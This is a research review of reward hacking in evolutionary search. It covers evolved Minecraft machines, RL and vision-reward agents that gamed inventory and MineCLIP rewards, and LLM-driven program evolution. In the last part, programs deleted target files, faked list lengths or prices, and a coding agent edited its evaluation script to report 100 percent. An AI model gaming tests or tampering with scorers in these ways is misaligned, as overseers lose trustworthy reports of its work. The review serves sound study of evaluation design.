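In the hand-built machine, neither redstone block ever touches a piston. Each powers pistons diagonally below it. This seems to depend on a quirk called quasi-connectivity, which TechMCDocs' *Piston* describes as a second way to power a piston. A piston responds to power from a neighbouring block, but also to anything that would power the space directly above it, even if that space is empty.

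Many players took this for a mistake. mojira.dev's *Droppers, Dispensers and Pistons activate when blocks are providing power diagonally*, an entry in the game's public bug tracker, has hundreds of duplicates. It also describes how a piston powered this way may not respond until something next to it changes, so it can stay retracted when it has power and extended when it has none.

Mojang, Minecraft's developer, closed the entry as "Works As Intended". According to a comment on mojira.dev, the developers had known about the behaviour and left it alone because builders found it useful. If so, they decided it was part of the game after players had come to rely on it.

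An evolved machine that used quasi-connectivity would therefore not be exploiting a flaw, at least by Mojang's standard. Grbic and colleagues would also have little reason to object, since their own example of a successful machine appears to use quasi-connectivity.

### A tower that reached its gold block

EvoCraft is a program that lets other software build and inspect structures in a running Minecraft world. Its three commands place a list of blocks, read all the blocks in a box, and fill a box with one kind of block. An evaluator can place a candidate, wait, and read the box again to see what has moved. *Meta-Diversity Search in Complex Systems, A Recipe for Artificial Open-Endedness* (2023), which proposes searching the same world without a target, points out that the interface shows only the type of each block, not hidden states such as whether a lever is on.

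Grbic and colleagues first let a person act as the fitness function. In each generation, the person chose one structure from several, and the algorithm produced variations on it. In three runs, one of the researchers picked whatever looked most interesting. In a fourth, the goal was a waterfall, so the researcher kept choosing structures that contained water. After 30 generations, the results looked like waterfalls.

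They then automated the choice. The first task was to grow a tower towards a gold block hanging in the air, 10 blocks north, 10 west and 10 up from the tower's base. Each tower's score was the distance between the gold and the tower's nearest block, so lower was better. Out of a population of 20, the best two towers became the parents of the next generation, and the best one also survived unchanged.

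Each tower's genome was a branching tree in which every block could have a neighbour to the north, to the west and above. To combine two parents, the program replaced a branch from one with a branch from the other. In the first generation, the chance of adding a neighbour in any direction fell from 0.5 to zero over ten layers, so no branch could be more than ten steps long. Getting next to the gold takes 29 steps, so evolution had to join branches end to end. It did so by generation 13, after testing about 260 towers.

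The task was easy because the branches could grow only in the three directions that led to the gold. Each block added to the end of a branch brought it closer to the gold until the branch had gone far enough in one of those directions. There was also no gravity, so the evaluator did not need to check for balance, even though a real tower leaning this far would collapse.

### Movers that gave one push

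For the second task, Grbic and colleagues wanted a machine that moved. They generated structures with a small neural network. It took the coordinates of each place in a box and determined whether that place held a block, which type, and which way the block faced. The population had ten members. The score was the distance between a structure's centre of mass at the start and ten seconds later.

The best machines moved their centre of mass by 0.2 blocks and then stopped. In each, a redstone block happened to lie next to a piston, which fired once and pushed part of the structure aside. A ten-block structure gets this score if two of its blocks move by one place. The hand-built machine would have scored 17, or 85 times as much.

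These machines resemble the swimmers in Taylor and Massey's experiments that gave one thrust and coasted. They are poor solutions rather than unintended optima, because a flying machine would have scored far higher if one had evolved.

The score did not guide evolution toward flying machines. A structure whose piston keeps pushing a slime block out and pulling it back has solved part of the problem, because its movement sets off more movement. But if the slime block is back in its original place when the ten seconds end, the structure scores zero, which is lower than the score of a structure that gives one useless push.

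### Why shaking could not outrank flying

In *Evolving Flying Machines in Minecraft Using Quality Diversity* (2023), Medina, Richey and colleagues addressed the problem by measuring how far a structure's centre of mass moved each second and adding up the distances. A structure now got credit for movement even if it ended where it began. Schrum's *Curriculum Vitae* lists their code as part of MM-NEAT, a public collection of tools for evolution.

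Suppose a ten-block structure swings five of its blocks back and forth by one place, moving its centre of mass half a block each time. Its old score would be 0 or 0.5, depending on when the test ended. If it swings once a second for ten seconds, its new score is 5. The new score favours structures that keep moving, which are better starting points for a flying machine than those that push once.

The new score also rewards shaking in place, although shaking was not itself a goal. If the program had only added up movement, a flying machine could have lost to a structure that shakes well. The program watched a region of 9 × 9 × 9 blocks around each candidate, and a machine that flew out of it after travelling four blocks would have earned about 4 points, less than the 5 points of the structure that swings.

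Medina and colleagues dealt with this by giving a fixed score of 55 to any structure once more than 6 of its blocks had left the region. They subtracted 0.1 for every block that stayed behind. If b is the number of blocks left behind, the score for flying is

55 − 0.1b.

Any flying machine of realistic size scores much higher than the best shaker. A flying machine that leaves nothing behind gets 55, and one that leaves 20 blocks gets 53, while shaking always scored less than 10. To score that low, a flying machine would have to leave more than 450 blocks behind, filling over 60 percent of the region's 729 places. The hand-built machine in *EvoCraft* has eight blocks.

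Sims tried to stop tall creatures from gaining anything by falling, whereas Medina and colleagues let structures gain by shaking but limited the gain so that it could not compete with the real goal of flight. Shaking could still hold a run back if evolution kept improving shaking structures and never found the arrangement needed for flight.

There may be ways around the rule, though these are speculation. The simplest is a machine that flies just far enough to get more than 6 blocks over the boundary and then jams, which would score as much as one that flew forever. A stationary structure at the edge of the region might also qualify, since one piston can push up to 12 blocks and could push seven of them across the boundary at once. An empty margin around the structure would prevent this, because a single push moves blocks by only one place.

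A third possibility depends on how a program counts blocks. An extended piston occupies two places, one for its base and one for its head, and the head disappears when the piston retracts. If a program treated every drop in the number of occupied places as blocks leaving, it would count seven retracting pistons as seven departures. Counting only the bases would prevent this.

The rule might also be too strict. The Minecraft Wiki describes a flying machine made of only six blocks: two observers, two slime blocks and two sticky pistons. If "more than 6" is taken literally, such a machine would not earn the 55 points unless it had an unnecessary seventh block.

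### How often each search found a flying machine

Medina and colleagues compared ordinary evolution, which selected only for score, with three versions of MAP-Elites, the algorithm that produced the six-legged robot's collection of gaits. MAP-Elites sorts candidates into a grid by their traits, so a low-scoring candidate can survive if its traits place it in a different cell from better ones.

One of the three versions sorted structures by their number of blocks, another by the number of blocks and the amount of empty space, and the third by the directions in which their pistons faced. Medina and colleagues tested every method with the original set of blocks and again with observers available. They did 30 runs of each, with about 60,100 evaluations per run. The numbers below are counts of the runs that produced a flying machine.

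| Search method | Original blocks | With observers |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 9 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| MAP-Elites, by block count | 3 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| MAP-Elites, by block count and empty space | 7 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| MAP-Elites, by piston direction | 21 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

In the first row, ordinary evolution found flying machines in nearly a third of its runs without a grid, which is already a clear improvement on *EvoCraft*. The new score accounts for part of this improvement, but the two projects also differed in other ways, including how long they searched, so the comparison does not isolate the score's effect.

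Sorting by piston direction worked best with either set of blocks. With the original blocks, it succeeded in 21 runs, while using the score alone succeeded in 9. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large in about one comparison in 250.

The result for block count, 3 successes against 9, is less certain, because two equally good methods would differ by this much about one time in ten. With observers, the score alone and the two grids based on block count were too close to separate. The figures do show that keeping a varied collection was not enough to help, and that the benefit depended on which differences the grid preserved.

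Observers made the task easier for every method. An observer can detect that a neighbouring part has moved and immediately power the next piston, so a machine does not need to bring a redstone block close to each piston at the right moment. This probably explains why successes with the block-count grid rose from 3 to 17. The search may have spent as much effort as before on unhelpful structures, but more of the possible designs worked.

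### A grid full of near-copies

Medina and colleagues found that the grid based on block count filled up with nearly identical structures. Suppose evolution finds an eight-block structure that shakes vigorously, and a mutation adds a ninth block at the side, where it does nothing useful. Under ordinary evolution, the new structure would compete with the old one and probably lose, because the extra block makes the centre of mass move slightly less. In the grid, the new structure goes into a different cell because it has nine blocks, so it only has to beat whatever nine-block structure is already there.

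Adding another spare block puts the same design in the cell for ten blocks, and adding one more puts it in the cell for eleven. Most of the structures in a nearly full grid would then be the same design with different amounts of useless material attached, so the number of filled cells would overstate the variety the search had found. Since the algorithm chooses its parents from the grid, it would also use most of its evaluations on variations of that design.

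This games the measure of diversity. The researchers wanted different designs that might lead to flight, but the measure they specified distinguished designs by their number of blocks. Channon's ever-longer bit strings likewise met their criterion without achieving what it was meant to capture. A quality diversity algorithm can be misspecified in its score or in the features that define its grid. Here the score worked as intended, and the features were at fault.

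Adding empty space as a second feature did not solve the problem, probably because a spare block can change this feature too. A block that sticks out from one side enlarges the structure's outline, which then encloses more empty places, so the near-copy again lands in a new cell.

Piston direction is harder to change by adding useless blocks. A structure with a spare slime or quartz block stays in the same cell and has to outscore the original. A near-copy can still reach a different cell, but it needs a spare piston.

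Piston direction is also closely related to flight. The hand-built machine needs two pistons facing forward and one facing backward, because one has to push the machine's parts ahead and another has to pull the rest after them. A grid sorted by piston direction keeps structures with opposing pistons, even when structures with all their pistons facing one way shake better. Medina and colleagues chose this feature themselves, and choosing it well takes some knowledge of how flying machines work. This better specification left less for evolution to discover, as in Taylor and Massey's experiments.

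### Rotated machines and stray ones

Some of the evolved machines stopped working when Medina and colleagues rotated them, although the score did not refer to any particular direction. The game's rules could explain this in two ways.

The first is the order of updates. Within one tick, the server processes blocks one after another, and the order can depend on which way a machine points. If two pistons are ready to move at the same time, the order determines which goes first. For this reason, players have to build one compact flying machine on the Minecraft Wiki facing a particular compass direction.

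Quasi-connectivity is the second possible cause, but it applies only to machines turned to face up or down. A piston that pushes a redstone block upward stays powered by the block above it, so it never retracts. A user comments on mojira.dev that four pistons can push a redstone block around in a horizontal circle, but that the same arrangement jams when it stands upright. Turning a machine from north to east does not change what lies above each piston, so the order of updates is the likelier cause for such turns.

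An evolved machine that works in only one direction has adapted to the conditions of its test, much as Thompson's tone circuit adapted to one corner of its chip. One direction was enough for Medina and colleagues, who were looking for machines that flew at all. Testing each candidate in several directions would select for designs that don't depend on the order of updates, but it would multiply the number of tests. The experiments already took about 14.4 million evaluations, which at ten seconds each would take more than four years to run one at a time.

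Medina and colleagues also encountered a bug in how observers were placed. An observer senses on one side and emits power from the other, so placing one wrongly can change or break a machine. Selection acts on the machine as built in the game, errors included, so evolution can find designs that work because of an error. A player who built such a machine from its genome would have to reproduce the error to make it fly.

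Testing many candidates at once in the same world created a different problem, because successful machines keep flying after their tests end, and many stop only when they hit something. A machine that flew into a neighbouring region could push the blocks there or stick to them. The interface reports only the types and positions of blocks, so an evaluator can't tell which candidate a block came from. A motionless structure might get credit for movement when another machine passed through its region, or even receive the 55 points when that machine left.

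Medina and colleagues therefore spaced their candidates apart and cleared away the blocks between tests. The sample code in *EvoCraft* similarly fills the whole area with air, then places its towers 20 blocks apart along a north–south line. That is enough space for towers, which don't move, but a machine like the hand-built one, which flies 17 blocks north in ten seconds, would reach the next candidate's plot within about 12 seconds.

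## Open-ended search in Minecraft and whether it invites exploits

Grbic and colleagues gave their machines a target, but they built EvoCraft for open-ended evolution. They wanted searches whose results would surprise them, and they announced a series of competitions to encourage this work. The first was the 2021 Minecraft Open-Endedness Challenge, a side track of GECCO, a conference on evolutionary computation. Entrants had to replace the fitness function, usually with a measure of novelty, which a search can also satisfy in trivial ways.

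### A contest judged by people

The AI company GoodAI (2021), whose researcher Nicholas Guttenberg won the $1,000 prize, lists the five judging criteria: divergence, diversity, complexity, ecological interactions and life-like properties. Hugo Cisneros, a runner-up, quotes the official wording in *Open-ended creation of hybrid creatures with Neural Cellular Automata*. Divergence meant that an algorithm should keep producing more complex output without slowing down. Ecological interactions meant that its creations should affect one another. The jury could also consider other qualities.

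Unlike a fitness function, a jury can refuse to reward an obvious trick. But divergence concerns a program's long-run behavior, and nobody can watch a program run forever. Cisneros says the jury evaluated his entry from a video and the code, so they had to judge endless novelty from a short sample.

### Circuits with new functions

Guttenberg's program kept discovering redstone circuits that turned inputs into outputs in different ways. According to GoodAI, he wanted to connect open-ended discovery with skills that a system can combine into new ones, and he compared an evolutionary search for novelty with deliberate design from components.

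The program searched for circuits with new functions rather than high scores. This avoids the problem that filled Medina and colleagues' grid with near-copies, because adding a block that does nothing doesn't change a circuit's function. GoodAI doesn't report how many circuits the program found or how it decided that two functions differed, so we can only infer the program's weak points.

Suppose the program compared only which outputs were on for each combination of inputs. Two inputs have four combinations, so a circuit with one output has 2⁴ = 16 possible functions, and the search soon runs out of new ones. With two outputs there are 16 × 16 = 256, but a program can produce all of them by placing two old circuits side by side and feeding both the same inputs. A third output raises the number to 4,096, and the count keeps growing with each added output even though the program has found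 nothing new since the first 16. If the program also compared output timing, it could get a "new" circuit by adding one more delay.

Engineers also build useful circuits by combining old ones. An adder consists of simpler circuits that feed into one another, unlike circuits that are only placed side by side. A measure based only on inputs and outputs could not easily distinguish the two.

### Searching for new measures of diversity

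The other runners-up were Mayalen Etcheverry and colleagues, who describe their entry in *Meta-Diversity Search in Complex Systems, A Recipe for Artificial Open-Endedness*. They grew patterns in a cellular automaton, a grid in which every cell repeatedly updates based on its neighbours, using the same rule. Each cell held a quantity for every type of block, and the type with the largest quantity appeared there. The genome set the starting pattern and the details of the rule. The grids were small, at 64 × 64 or 32 × 32 cells in two dimensions and 16 × 16 × 16 in three.

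Their search algorithm, Holmes, used a neural network to summarise each pattern in a few numbers. Holmes chose a target summary, took the stored pattern whose summary was closest, mutated its genome and ran the result. When the network stopped getting better at reconstructing patterns from their summaries, Holmes froze it, sorted the patterns into groups and trained a new network for each group. Each new network gave the search another way to measure diversity.

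Etcheverry and colleagues did this because a search can be highly diverse by one measure and poor by others, and they think no single measure captures interesting diversity. Block counts are an example of this problem. Adding measures makes it harder for one bad measure to control the whole search, but it doesn't guarantee that any of the new measures is good.

They report no exploit, but their design suggests two possible ones. A family of noisy patterns would also stall the network's progress, because noise is hard to compress, and Holmes might then train further networks to subdivide the noise. They required a minimum number of patterns before a split, but noisy patterns could meet that minimum. The same pattern shifted by a few cells might also get a different summary, and so count as a discovery.

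Neither exploit would involve Minecraft's rules, because the patterns grew outside the game, which Etcheverry and colleagues say they used mainly as a "renderer". They suggested growing patterns inside the game instead and rewarding those whose centre of mass moved, in the hope of finding flying machines. A similar score had given Grbic and colleagues machines that pushed once and stopped.

### Half giraffe, half gorilla

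Cisneros used neural cellular automata, in which the update rule is a small neural network. He trained one network to grow pictures of four animals, each from its own small arrangement of cells, called a seed. The network could also repair damaged pictures. For some animals, one part of the seed grew into the head and another into the body, so a player could combine the head part of a giraffe's seed with the body part of a gorilla's to grow a hybrid.

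Human choice replaced the fitness function. Cisneros writes that the system is not open-ended by itself and needs people to play with the seeds. He also admits that it has no proper ecological interactions and that its diversity comes from the animals in the training set.

For divergence, he argues that players can keep combining seeds for as long as they want on ever larger canvases. This is true, but it would be a trivial way to meet the criterion. If a canvas has room for ten parts and each can come from any of four animals, there are 4¹⁰ arrangements, or about a million. Adding room for an eleventh part raises that to about four million. These hybrids would be new in the same limited way as Channon's ever longer bit strings. A player would presumably get bored long before seeing them all, which gives some protection against this kind of padding but also ends the search.

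### Buildings that differ from other buildings

The most detailed evidence about novelty measures in Minecraft comes from outside the competition. In *Open-Ended Evolution for Minecraft Building Generation*, Barthet, Liapis and Yannakakis (2022) evolved buildings whose only objective was to differ from one another. Each building occupied a space of 20 × 20 × 20 blocks, and its genome was a small network that determined which blocks were solid.

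A series of repair rules then turned the solid shape into a building. The program deleted floating pieces and kept only the largest structure. It made the lowest layer a floor, turned any block with nothing above it into roof, hollowed out places enclosed on all sides, and made the rest walls. The building also needed a place for an entrance that was next to interior space and at least three blocks high.

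To measure novelty, Barthet and colleagues used an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a building into 256 numbers and reconstructs it from them. If q(i) is the list of numbers for building i, its novelty is

n(i) = (1/15) × Σ |q(i) − q(m)|,

where the sum runs over the 15 most similar buildings in the current population and an archive of earlier novel ones, and the bars denote distance. After every 100 generations, the program retrained the autoencoder on buildings it had found novel, which changed what would count as novel next. Each experiment had ten such rounds, with ten populations of 200 buildings.

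The researchers compared three ways of retraining the autoencoder with two controls, one autoencoder they never retrained and one with random weights. They checked the novelty measure against a separate measure of diversity that compared buildings block by block. The two measures had a correlation of 0.84 when the program retrained on its archives of novel buildings, 0.53 when it used only the latest populations, and 0.35 when it used the final populations of all previous rounds. Squaring the last figure gives about 0.12, so in that version a building's novelty score was a very weak predictor of how much its blocks differed from those of other buildings.

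The untrained autoencoder scored slightly higher on block-by-block diversity than any other version, but its buildings looked far noisier. A researcher who relied on this measure alone might have chosen the untrained version.

Barthet and colleagues conclude that retraining gives better open-ended complexity than a fixed autoencoder, but their own inspection of the buildings only partly supports this. The retrained versions moved further from the starting populations in at least two of the three cases, but they saw no significant jump in structural complexity. They also acknowledge that the lack of further constraints shows in the results, and that the interiors are empty.

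The repair rules made it easy for a structure to qualify as a building. They turn the bottom layer of a solid cube five blocks wide into a floor, the top layer into a roof, and the 27 blocks in the middle into interior space. The remaining walls are three blocks high, which leaves room for an entrance. The researchers made test buildings by running random cuboids through the same rules. The rules therefore supplied much of what made the evolved structures look like buildings, but it would be harsh to call the results exploits, because good architecture was never a goal of the search.

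A novelty measure can reward noise. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent playing Pokémon Red that earned a reward whenever the screen looked sufficiently different from every screen it had stored. It left the first room quickly, then stayed near some flowers and water, where the animation kept producing new screens. The developer fixed this by requiring a larger difference. Minecraft also has moving water and animals, so a novelty reward based on its screen could have the same flaw.

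### Rewards for items that nobody crafted

Most work on Minecraft agents uses either reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to maximize reward, or language models trained on text that includes information about the game. Clear published exploits are rare. The best one appears in Dharna and colleagues' 2026 collection, although the experiments date from 2022.

Researchers at OpenAI trained a model to imitate people in online Minecraft videos, then used reinforcement learning to improve it, rewarding it for obtaining items on the way to a diamond pickaxe, one of the game's best tools. The agent learned to click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory quickly enough that the item appeared there without being crafted. The agent couldn't use the item, and the game didn't record any crafting, but the reward function counted it.

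A phantom crafting table earned the same reward as a real one, but the agent couldn't make a pickaxe with it. The researchers suspected that this was the main reason the agent failed to progress. The glitch was in the game, but it became an exploit because the reward function checked the inventory. A reward for crafting events would presumably have excluded phantom tables.

The original results fit this explanation only partly. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) reports that the agent trained from the general model learned to mine iron ore and craft furnaces, which requires working pickaxes. It failed at the next step, smelting iron, which the researchers thought it was too unlikely to try by chance. Its average reward was near 13. Each diamond pickaxe earned 8 points, with no limit on the number, so the agent clearly wasn't being rewarded repeatedly for phantom ones. The glitch may have affected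 only other runs or only some items.

The phantom crafting did not occur when the researchers started from a model that had been trained further on the first minutes of human games. That agent's average reward was about 25, and it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent of its ten-minute episodes. Dharna and colleagues suggest that it could already craft properly and could get more reward by continuing than by using the glitch.

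There is less evidence about language-model agents. *MineNPC-Task* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 44 tasks, divided into 216 subtasks. The agent could use only the game's public interfaces, and small programs checked its results using evidence from the game world. It failed about a third of the subtasks, with problems such as missing preconditions and faulty code, not shortcuts. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and we can infer little from a model that struggles with ordinary tasks about what a much stronger one would find.

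Competition organisers have expected shortcuts. AIcrowd's *challenge rules* for a Minecraft agent contest let agents act only through the official interface and forbid them from extracting any other information from the simulator.

### Hunting chickens by looking at the sky

Some researchers avoid writing a separate reward for each task by training a model to recognise success. *MineDojo* (2022) introduced MineCLIP, which compares an agent's last 16 video frames with a written goal. If P is the probability it gives to the goal and N is the number of descriptions it chooses from, the reward at each step is

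max(P − 1/N, 0).

With ten descriptions, a pure guess has a probability of 0.1 and earns nothing, while a probability of 0.4 earns 0.3.

*Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) reports that agents trained on this reward to hunt a chicken tended to keep looking at the sky. Their success rate was 0.0 percent in all four runs, each of a million steps. The researchers inferred that looking at the sky earned a high reward, and blamed training videos whose speech did not match what was on the screen.

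An agent might have a success rate of zero because hunting is hard to learn, so the rate alone doesn't prove that the agent gamed its reward. The persistent staring is better evidence, though we would need to see the rewards it earned to be sure. After the researchers retrained MineCLIP on cleaner videos, agents caught the chicken 15.3 percent of the time, with large differences between runs. The researchers then changed the training to give agents more reward when the animal looked larger on the screen, which usually meant it was closer. This raised the success rate to 26.1 percent.

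A second weakness of the original reward was that it stayed about equally high whenever the right animal was in view. *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured how closely the reward followed an agent's distance from its target. A reward that always rose as the agent got closer would have a rank correlation of −1 with distance, and MineCLIP's ranged from −0.37 for cows to −0.59 for sheep. In these experiments, a kill earned 100 points and ended the episode, which could last at most 200 steps. An agent that earned 0.5 points per step by watching the animal for 200 steps could therefore collect as much as one that killed it at once.

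*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) gives the MineCLIP reward only when the score reaches a new maximum for the episode. This should limit exploits, because an agent that keeps staring at the same view soon gets no more reward. The agent could still get one reward for looking at the sky.

### Does Minecraft invite exploits?

There are good reasons to expect exploits in Minecraft. Etcheverry and colleagues count 255 types of block, which makes more than 32,000 possible pairs even before counting positions and settings. No researcher can check them all. Some interactions are quirks, such as quasi-connectivity, that the developers kept because players used them in their builds. The developers also made the game for entertainment, not measurement. An unusable phantom item is a minor nuisance to a player, but it can ruin a training run that rewards items in the inventory.

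On the other hand, blocks occupy whole-number positions and change at fixed ticks. A piston moves a block exactly one place, so a machine made of blocks can't gain distance from the small numerical errors that Sims's swimmers used. Researchers can also watch a suspicious machine one tick at a time and look up the rule involved. These advantages over a physics engine apply less to animals and players, which move continuously.

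The small number of published exploits may make Minecraft look safer than it is, because few strong searches have run in it. Grbic and colleagues' search never produced more than a single push, and a search that can't find a flying machine is unlikely to find an obscure bug. Etcheverry and colleagues kept their search outside the game's physics. In another game, NetHack, Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that met its goal by eating a mould and hallucinating the character it was supposed to find, which earlier, weaker algorithms had not discovered.

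Still, in the known cases, the weak point has been the code that researchers add to turn a game into a score or a measure of novelty. The phantom crafting table needed a bug in the game, but it mattered only because of how researchers checked for success. The sky-watching agents and the near-identical machines in Medina and colleagues' grid needed no bug. Minecraft's block rules seem no more exploitable than an ordinary physics engine, and probably less so.

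### A flying machine as exploit or invention

It would be hard to agree on a list of Minecraft exploits. Flying machines, for example, depend on pistons without recoil and power that never runs out. In a simulation of real physics, such a machine would be as clear an exploit as Sims's creatures that moved by hitting themselves.

Minecraft's rules were not meant to conserve energy or momentum, so a flying machine does not defeat their purpose. Players treat flying machines as inventions, and so did Medina and colleagues, who set out to evolve one. A flying machine passes the test of whether the designer would keep the result.

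The same machine could fail that test in a different experiment. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent can plan a bridge, so she asks it to cross a ravine, and it rides across on a flying machine. The agent has reached the other side using only permitted blocks, but she still doesn't know whether it can plan a bridge. She would probably ban pistons and repeat the experiment, even if she also saved a copy of the machine.

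## Programs evolved against tests, from GenProg to AlphaEvolve

In most of the Minecraft cases, the weak point was the code that researchers wrote to turn the game into a score. When the candidates are computer programs, nearly the whole environment is code of that kind, an evaluator that runs each program on some tests and counts what it gets right. Researchers have evolved programs this way for many years. In recent systems a language model writes the mutations, and several papers from 2026 document how the resulting programs got high scores without doing their tasks.

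### Repairs that passed the tests

GenProg is a system for fixing bugs automatically. Given a faulty program and a set of tests, it evolves altered versions of the program. The more tests a version passes, the more offspring it is likely to have. Lehman and colleagues, who include two of GenProg's creators, Stephanie Forrest and Westley Weimer, say that it often works, but they also describe three projects in which it produced something other than a fix.

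Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, but not whether they were the same numbers as in the input. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. The researchers had written the tests with human programmers in mind, and a person repairing a sorting program would not throw the numbers away.

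In another experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. One of them had deleted the text files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when the files were missing. Other programs then got perfect scores too, without inheriting anything from it, and selection no longer favored good repairs over bad ones.

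A third project limited how much processor time a program could use, to stop programs from running endlessly. Some evolved programs slept forever, which uses no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would presumably have caught them.

Lehman and colleagues report that changing the score or forbidding certain behaviours eventually led to working repairs in all three projects. The empty-list exploit needed only a gap in the score. The other two exploits depended on the computer that ran the tests, one on its file system and the other on how it measures processor time.

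### When a language model writes the mutations

GenProg changes programs at random, whereas AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a language model to make the changes. According to Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the user supplies a statement of the problem in ordinary language, a simple starting program, and an evaluation function that scores any candidate. AlphaEvolve repeatedly gives the model an existing program to edit, then runs and scores the result. A run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) note in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* that AlphaEvolve improved on matrix multiplication algorithms that had stood for over 50 years.

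A language model has learned from a great deal of existing code, so its edits usually run and often make sense. It can also make several coordinated changes at once, which helps when a solution earns no reward until most of its parts are in place, as with flying machines in the Minecraft searches. The same can be true of elaborate exploits. Random mutation would have to assemble such an exploit piece by piece with no reward along the way, whereas a language model can write it in one edit.

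Some newer systems also evolve candidates that can act on their surroundings. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from a group that includes Jeff Clune, evolves coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the code that gives the model its instructions, its tools and the loop it runs in. Only the harness evolves. These agents can run commands and edit any file they have permission to edit, which may include the code that scores them.

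### Answers that nobody counted

Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They describe reward hacking as a frequent problem but give no count. One user told them about a run in which AlphaEvolve invented a new kind of list and changed what its length meant.

This worked even though AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation function. The user gave no further details, but Python, the language these programs use, makes it fairly easy. Suppose an evaluator receives a list of numbers, checks that each one is allowed, and uses the length of the list as the score. A program can define its own type of list, which holds three valid numbers but gives its length as 1,000. The evaluator checks the three numbers and then awards a score of 1,000, because its unchanged code calls the length function defined in the candidate program.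 The evaluator could avoid this by copying the numbers into an ordinary list and counting them there.

A much simpler change had a similar effect in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026). When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in a cache that can take up more memory than the model itself. Poudel and colleagues used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to evolve policies for deciding which tokens to keep. They scored each policy by how well the model answered questions after the policy had discarded most of the cache.

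Two of their runs produced policies that scored 95.6, while the model with its full cache scored 95.7. The researchers thought this was suspiciously close, and found that both policies were keeping every token. The original code moved the k most important tokens to the end of the list, then took the last k. A mutation had removed the five characters that took the last k, so the policies returned the whole list, and the evaluator never checked how many tokens it got back. The researchers restored those characters and tested the policies with 12 percent of the cache, and the scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0. The team's best policy, from another run, scored 84.6.

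A language model made this edit, but deleting five characters requires no knowledge of programming. Random mutation can do it too, and GenProg's empty list was no more sophisticated.

### An audit of five scorers

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, looked for such gaps systematically. They had logs of 600 searches, 40 for each combination of three evolutionary methods and five tasks. They took the best programs from these searches and checked whether each program did the whole task.

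In one of the tasks, a program has to schedule 300 database transactions for high throughput. The highest-scoring program scheduled only 3 of them, and it scored about five times as high as the best program the researchers got without evolution. Once one such program exists, selection favours its descendants. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score.

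The last column of the table counts the runs whose best program failed the check.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | 3 of 300 transactions placed | 3 of 120 |
| Broadcasting data (Cloudcast) | No data delivered | 2 of 113 |
| Broadcasting data (Cloudcast) | A false price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving a language model (PRISM) | 2 percent of requests answered | 22 of 120 |
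| Packing circles in a square | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Placing points in a triangle (Heilbronn) | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

Only 2.5 percent of the scheduling runs ended with an exploit ranked first, but researchers usually do many runs and keep the best result. At that rate, the best result from 40 runs would be an exploit about 64 percent of the time.

The exploit also made evolution look much more effective on the scheduling task than it was. Oved and colleagues compared each method with a control in which the language model wrote 8,000 programs without seeing earlier attempts. One method appeared to beat this control by a factor of 5.06. When the researchers counted only programs that placed all 300 transactions, the factor fell to 1.02.

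The two scorers with no exploits both checked the programs' output. For example, the Heilbronn scorer rejected any answer with a point outside the triangle. Geometric answers may be easier to check, but the task doesn't explain everything, because when Ishibashi and colleagues evolved circle-packing programs with a different evaluator, some scored above 10 billion. Their experiments also used stronger models that could edit files, so the evaluator may not be the only reason for the difference.

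### Programs that supplied or rewrote their own scores

The false price in the table came from the Cloudcast task, where a program plans how to send data across a network as cheaply as possible. The simulator calculated each plan's price from the connection data in the plan itself, not from the network the task supplied. A program could therefore deliver all the data at a reported price that was a fraction of the true one. Running the program again gave the same false price, so Oved and colleagues could detect the exploit only by comparing the plan's network with the real one.

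In a later run of 1,500 iterations, Poudel and colleagues wanted the language model to change only the formula that ranks tokens. Comments in the file marked the rest of the code, including the function that takes the top k, as off limits. But OpenEvolve did not enforce these markers, and its prompt did not mention them.

By iteration 1,073, the leading program ranked tokens with the same three signals as the team's best policy and scored 90.7, almost as high as that policy. By iteration 1,264, a new program led with 95.6, and in it an edit to the supposedly locked function had removed the same five characters as before. Poudel and colleagues reported the earlier program as the result of the run, although the search had discarded it in favour of the exploit.

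In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent can edit the scorer. They evolved harnesses for agents that write secure code, and normally protected the files that define the score. When they removed the protection, the agent went straight to the evaluation script, and the run reported 100 percent on every measure. GenProg's broken program had deleted its target files through a random edit, whereas a coding agent can look for the relevant file and change it.

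### Agents fitted to the tasks they had seen

Yu and colleagues also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's published code on SecRepoBench, a set of tasks in which an agent fills in missing code in real C and C++ projects. The new code has to work and withstand a known attack. They used 30 tasks for evolution and held out others, including 30 with unfamiliar types of crash.

On the tasks used for evolution, the share of secure solutions rose from 56.7 to 76.7 percent, a gain of six tasks. On the unfamiliar crash types, it stayed at 46.7 percent. Several evolved agents contained code specific to the first 30 tasks. One treated every bug as a read past the end of a block of memory, reached through the same text-decoding code. Another worked through a list of fixes that made sense only for writes past the end of a block.

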